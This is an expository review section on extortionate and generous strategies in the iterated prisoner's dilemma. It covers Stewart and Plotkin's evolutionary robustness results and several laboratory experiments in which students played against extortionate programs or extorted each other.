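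Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out which of those strategies can last. They call a strategy robust if a single mutant has at most a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference. In the donation game with weak selection, where payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom, a zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible mutant if and only if its baseline is R and its factor is above 1 and at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). The limit is 1.5 for five players and 1.97 for a hundred, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. The robust strategies are generous, but players with a factor above the limit could lose too much to defectors before the defectors died out.

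The condition covers mutants with any memory, because a longer memory can't help a mutant against a memory-one resident, and two mutants can't earn more than R from each other as long as S + T is below 2R. If the population has more than two members, any zero-determinant strategy with a lower baseline, including every extortioner, loses to some robust generous strategy.

The first table in this section shows the same result for a direct contest. In a population of extortioners with χ = 3 and generous players with factor 2, the generous players earn more in every mixture if there are at least five players. They lose each match against an extortioner, 1.40 to 2.20, but they earn 3 against each other, while extortioners earn 1 against each other.

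Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that all started with extortionate strategies, and their average baseline moved from P toward R. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. This is consistent with the finding that large populations mostly use something like Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, because the robust generous strategies occupy such a tiny part of the space of strategies that a population can still spend most of its time elsewhere. Stewart and Plotkin also show that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is not robust, and that generous strategies outperform it under some conditions, particularly when mutations are frequent.

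Generosity isn't stable either. In a population of generous players, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. They don't punish defectors, who can then invade. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, populations therefore cycle from defection through extortion to generosity and back, and larger populations spend more of their time cooperating. According to *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), Stewart and Plotkin later reached the less optimistic conclusion that making the game more flexible can let selfish strategies do better, even in a large population.

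## Do people give in to extortion?

In the models of evolving populations, players change strategy only because another one earns more. People may also care how the money is divided, and they have to work out a best reply from a few dozen or a few hundred rounds. Several research groups have paid students to play against extortionate computer programs, and others have watched whether students extort each other. The people facing an extortioner did not come to cooperate in nearly every round in any of these experiments. They came closest in a long game when they knew their opponent was a machine.

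### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

For their 2014 paper, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs were the usual ones in units of ten cents: 30 cents each for mutual cooperation, 10 cents each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 50 cents for the defector and nothing for the cooperator. The students knew they would play many rounds, but not how many or whether their opponent was a person.

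Each student met one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The strong extortioner was (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) with an opening defection, one of the χ = 3 strategies described earlier. A student earned most against any of the four by always cooperating. The table gives average payoffs per round in cents, and the last column shows what the program and the student would have averaged in a very long game if the student had always cooperated:

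| Program | Students | Program's average | Student's average | Student's cooperation | Program and student under full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortioner (χ = 3) | 16 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 30% | 37.3 and 19.1 |
| Mild extortioner (χ = 1.5) | 14 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 40% | 33.1 and 25.4 |
| Mildly generous (factor 1.5) | 14 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 65% | 30 and 30 |
| Strongly generous (factor 3) | 16 | 23.7 | 28.0 | 70% | 30 and 30 |

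The extortioners beat 29 of their 30 opponents and tied with the other, a student who cooperated in only one round. The generous programs lost to 16 of their 30 opponents and tied with the other 14, yet they earned over 18% more than the extortioners on average. No extortioner reached the 30 cents that mutual cooperation pays, and the most successful one averaged 28.

The extortioners earned less because students cooperated with them about half as often as with the generous programs, in 34% of rounds compared with 68%. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. Of the 30 students facing an extortioner, four cooperated in all of the last ten rounds and a third cooperated in none of them.

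Hilbe and colleagues describe withholding cooperation from an extortioner as costly punishment. Among students who faced the strong extortioner, cooperating ten percentage points less was associated with a loss of 2.9 cents per round for the program and 1.1 cents for the student. That ratio of 2.6 is close to the ratios that researchers build into experiments on punishment. But the extortion line would produce a ratio of about 3 whatever the student's motive, so the ratio doesn't show whether students meant to hurt the program. Withholding cooperation also cost little, since the average student facing the strong extortioner gave up less than €4 over the whole game and received a separate €10 fee for showing up.

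### Fairness, habit or slow learning

Hilbe and colleagues think many students withheld cooperation because the split was unfair. More than half of all students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. A student who maximises earnings against a generous program also gets an equal split, whereas the most profitable reply to an extortioner leads to the most unequal result. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that slow learning explains the difference, because the generous programs were just as random and offered similar financial rewards for cooperating.

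A simple habit of returning cooperation could produce similar numbers, though. Over all four programs, students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. The first figure barely varied between programs, and the second was highest, at 35%, with the strongly generous one. A player who always followed the average rates would cooperate in about 33% of rounds against the strong extortioner, which itself cooperated in only 17%, and in about 65% against the strongly generous program. The students actually cooperated in 30% and 70%. Most of the gap could therefore arise even if nobody noticed that the extortioner was taking more than its share.

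Extortion is harder to notice than an unfair offer in an ultimatum game, because an extortioner's moves look like those of a somewhat unreliable Tit for Tat player and its advantage shows only in the total payoffs. The four students who cooperated throughout the last ten rounds said they had wanted to establish mutual cooperation, although most of them had realised the opponent was somewhat more selfish.

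McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, used the same data to compare two kinds of learner. The selfish learner is the hill climber discussed earlier. The fairness-minded learner tries to shrink the gap between the players' payoffs when it is large and to raise their total when it is small. In simulations, the selfish learner came to cooperate as much with the strong extortioner as with the strongly generous program, while the fairness-minded learner cooperated fully only with the generous program.

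The students behaved more like the fairness-minded learner. In the first three rounds, they cooperated 31% of the time against both programs. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortioner. The difference in overall cooperation between the two mild programs was smaller and not statistically significant. This fits the fairness explanation, since earnings and equality conflict less when the extortioner is mild.

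This is weaker evidence against slow learning than it looks. The simulated selfish learner compared the expected payoffs of whole strategies and had 100 chances to revise its own, whereas a student sees one random outcome at a time and has only 60 rounds. A student who cared only about money could easily still be at 33% by the end.

### Longer games against a known machine

A longer game gives people more time to learn, and telling them that the opponent is a program should weaken any wish for a fair split. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied both in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University and used the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 and the strong extortioner and strongly generous program from the 2014 experiment. Half the students played 60 rounds and half played 500. After that, the game ended with probability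 0.1 after each further round, so that no one knew which round would be the last. They told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Each combination of length, information and program had 32 students. Students could note down every round on paper.

| Rounds | Told about the program? | Which program earned more | Students' cooperation with the extortioner over the game |
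|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | yes | Extortioner, 2.94 to 2.26 | rose |
| 500 | no | Generous | fell |
| 60 | yes | No clear difference | no clear trend |
| 60 | no | Generous | no clear trend |

The last row shows the 2014 result replicated with students in another country, so the choice of subjects doesn't explain the disagreement between the two studies.

In the first row, the students who faced the extortioner cooperated in 56% of the first hundred rounds and 76% of the last hundred. Those who faced the generous program cooperated in 51% and 72%. With cooperation rates so similar, the extortioner earned more because it took a larger share. Over the whole game, half of the 32 extortioners averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. More than half did in the later rounds, and the extortioners as a group averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds.

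Wang and colleagues also found that the payoffs followed the predicted lines. The extortion line implies that students facing the extortioner averaged about 1.65, while those facing the generous program averaged about 2.75.

Slow learning can't fully explain the earlier result, because students who played 500 rounds without knowing they faced a program cooperated less and less with the extortioner. Concern for fairness toward another person can't fully explain it either, because students who knew they faced a program but played only 60 rounds still cooperated significantly more with the generous program than with the extortioner. McAvoy and colleagues write that this difference disappears once people know they face a computer, but in these data it disappeared only in the 500-round game. *Extortion* (Milinski, 2021), a review of the human experiments, describes the results of Wang and colleagues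 as similar to those of 2014, which fits their short games but not the long game in which students knew they faced a program.

Students who were told that they faced a fixed program knew that no other person was profiting from their cooperation, which should make an unequal split easier to accept. They also knew that the program wouldn't change its strategy, so there was no point in holding out for better terms, as a player might in the ultimatum reading of the game. Either fact could explain why cooperation rose. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would treat a human who played a fixed strategy the same way as a computer, and whether knowing that a strategy is fixed helps people find a good reply sooner. Some of their students did not cooperate more even after hundreds of rounds, and the researchers don't know whether those students failed to realize that cooperating would earn them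 more or realized it and refused.

### When people do the extorting

A program can't be tempted or worn down by a partner's refusal, so *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) paired 102 biology students in Kiel with each other to test whether people extort and whether their partners can stop them. Each pair played 49 rounds for the same payoffs of 30, 0, 50 and 10 cents, without knowing how long the game would last. Fifteen pairs had no extra reward. In 18 pairs, one player chosen at random could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and both players knew who it was. In another 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus.

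| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were cooperative | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average payoff per round, in cents | 23.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The bonus was worth about 20 cents per round, roughly as much as a player earned from the game. When only one player in a pair could win it, ten of 18 did. Becks and Milinski classed 19 players in the two bonus treatments as extortioners. In the pairs without a bonus, they classed none as extortioners and nine as generous.

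The extortioners' partners tried to discipline them by defecting often, although cooperating more would have raised the partners' own earnings. As a result, the extortioners made less from the game than the generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only once Becks and Milinski added the €10. But the extortioners did not give way. When only one player could win the bonus, the extortioners reciprocated their partner's cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. When either could win it, the rate stayed about the same. Refusal works on an X who wants a high payoff from the game, but the bonus paid X for something else. A partner could still have blocked the bonus by defecting in every round, but two players doing so would have earned only 10 cents a round.

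The label "extortioner" is loose here, and Becks and Milinski say that the behaviour is not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. They first picked out players who had earned at least 10% more than a partner whose own earnings did not drop when that partner cooperated most, and then tested whether those players' results looked extortionate. This selection builds part of the pattern into the data. The same goes for the generous players, who qualified only if they had earned less than their partners.

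After the game, players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average rating of 2.0. When only the extortioner could win the bonus, extortioners received an average rating of 5.1 and gave their partners 2.75.

Power over the partner can replace the bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one "double player" in each group played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players" for 60 rounds, with the same payoffs of 30, 0, 50 and 10 cents. The 167 students saw every move in their group but did not know how long the game would last. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the double player could swap this person in for one of the other two.

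Without the option to swap, double players averaged 20.7 cents per game and single players 18.8. With the option, double players averaged 24.3 cents and single players 19.4. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski counted a double player as an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and their more cooperative partner earned more than their less cooperative one. One of the 17 double players without the option met both conditions, and 13 of the 29 with it did.

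Those 13 extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and averaged 27.1 cents, while their partners cooperated in 59% and averaged 16.1 cents. The extortioners' gain over the 10 cents from mutual defection was 2.8 times their partners' gain, close to a χ of 3, although nobody had taught them a formula. In the groups without an extortioner, both sides cooperated 52% of the time and averaged 22.1 cents.

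However, the partners could be replaced, unlike Y in Press and Dyson's game. Single players who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer had a 51% chance of losing their place, compared with 17% for the others. A player who lost it earned nothing for at least ten rounds, which is worse than mutual defection. In questionnaires, many replaced students said they regretted resisting. So the extortioners got cooperation partly through the threat of replacement.

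In his review, Milinski concludes from such experiments that about 40% of people may be "potential extortioners disguised as nice folks". That share comes from situations with a bonus or with power over the partner, and it was one in 17 in the groups without the option to swap. Milinski also calls extortion prosocial because it is mostly cooperative and leads others to cooperate. But the strong extortioner of 2014 cooperated in only 17% of rounds, and the double players who extorted in 37%, because neither got full cooperation from its partners.

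Groups may even prefer an extortioner who acts on their behalf. Milinski et al. (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, used a ten-round game in which six players had to raise a target sum together. In one version, the players were representatives whom their subgroups could re-elect or vote out between games. A group that misses the target risks losing all its money, so the other representatives can't punish a low contributor without endangering themselves. Defecting against an extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma costs much less.

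### When the terms are visible

In all these games, players had to infer how much the other side was holding back. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) gave some players that information directly. Their 112 students at the University of Trento played a simultaneous trust game in which, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, only one of the two players gains by defecting against a cooperator. The other player, who takes the role of Y, does best to cooperate whenever X cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Mutual cooperation pays each player 4.

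Students kept their role but met a new partner in every round, for at least 20 rounds. Before moving, Y saw either X's last move or the share of all previous rounds in which X had cooperated. The students also played a version in which they submitted a strategy in advance and a computer carried it out.

When Y saw only the last move, no X averaged more than 4. When Y saw the share, ten of 29 X players averaged more than 4 in direct play, and 17 of 29 did with submitted strategies, where the most common choice was to cooperate 75% of the time. D'Arcangelo and colleagues had predicted this. Unlike a Y who sees only the last move, a Y who sees the share can hold X to its terms, as can the Y in the previous section who keeps count of X's defections.

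People accepted a good deal of inequality once they could see it. Every Y whom D'Arcangelo and colleagues could classify tolerated some defection by X, and the most common rule was to cooperate if X did so at least half the time. An X who cooperated only a quarter of the time left Y no better off than mutual defection, yet 28% of the classified players accepted this in direct play and 17% did with submitted strategies. D'Arcangelo and colleagues note that in ultimatum games rarely more than 10% of people accept the least favourable offers.

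These results don't carry over directly to extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. X had a fixed chance of cooperating whatever Y did, and in the prisoner's dilemma Y's best reply to that is to defect every time. Because partners changed, Y also had no reason to hold out for better terms, which would have gone to somebody else.

### How close people came to always cooperating

The next table shows the main results on the payoff scale 3, 0, 5, 1, with X as the extortioner. The last row gives the prediction for a Y who plays the best reply to χ = 3.

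| Situation | Rounds | Y's cooperation | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with χ = 3, Y not told | 60 | 30% | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Program with χ = 3, Y told | 500 | 68% | 2.94 | about 1.65 |
| Person who could replace Y | 60 | 59% | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Prediction for χ = 3 | endless | 100% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The theory describes the payoffs well but people's choices less well. Programs that played extortionate strategies got the larger share, and people who cooperated more earned more themselves but raised the program's earnings even more. Cooperation with an extortionate program clearly rose only in the most favourable design, and even there students defected in about a quarter of the last hundred rounds.

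Other research has done little to fill the gaps. *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* (2024) notes that only a few studies have matched people with strategies of this kind. In that study, people played against programs whose cooperation probabilities came from simulated decisions to accept or reject ultimatums and varied with each participant's own choices. People cooperated more than the programs but failed to overcome extortion by the individualistic ones. Because the programs differed between participants, the study can't show how people learn to respond to a single fixed extortion line.

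Comparing the designs suggests that people give in when they have time to learn and little reason to resist. Resistance is less attractive when people know their opponent is a machine, when there is a threat of replacement, or when they will never meet their partner again. In none of these experiments was Y told that X's strategy was fixed while a real person collected X's earnings. That design would show whether people resist because they dislike unfair shares or because they hope X will offer better terms.
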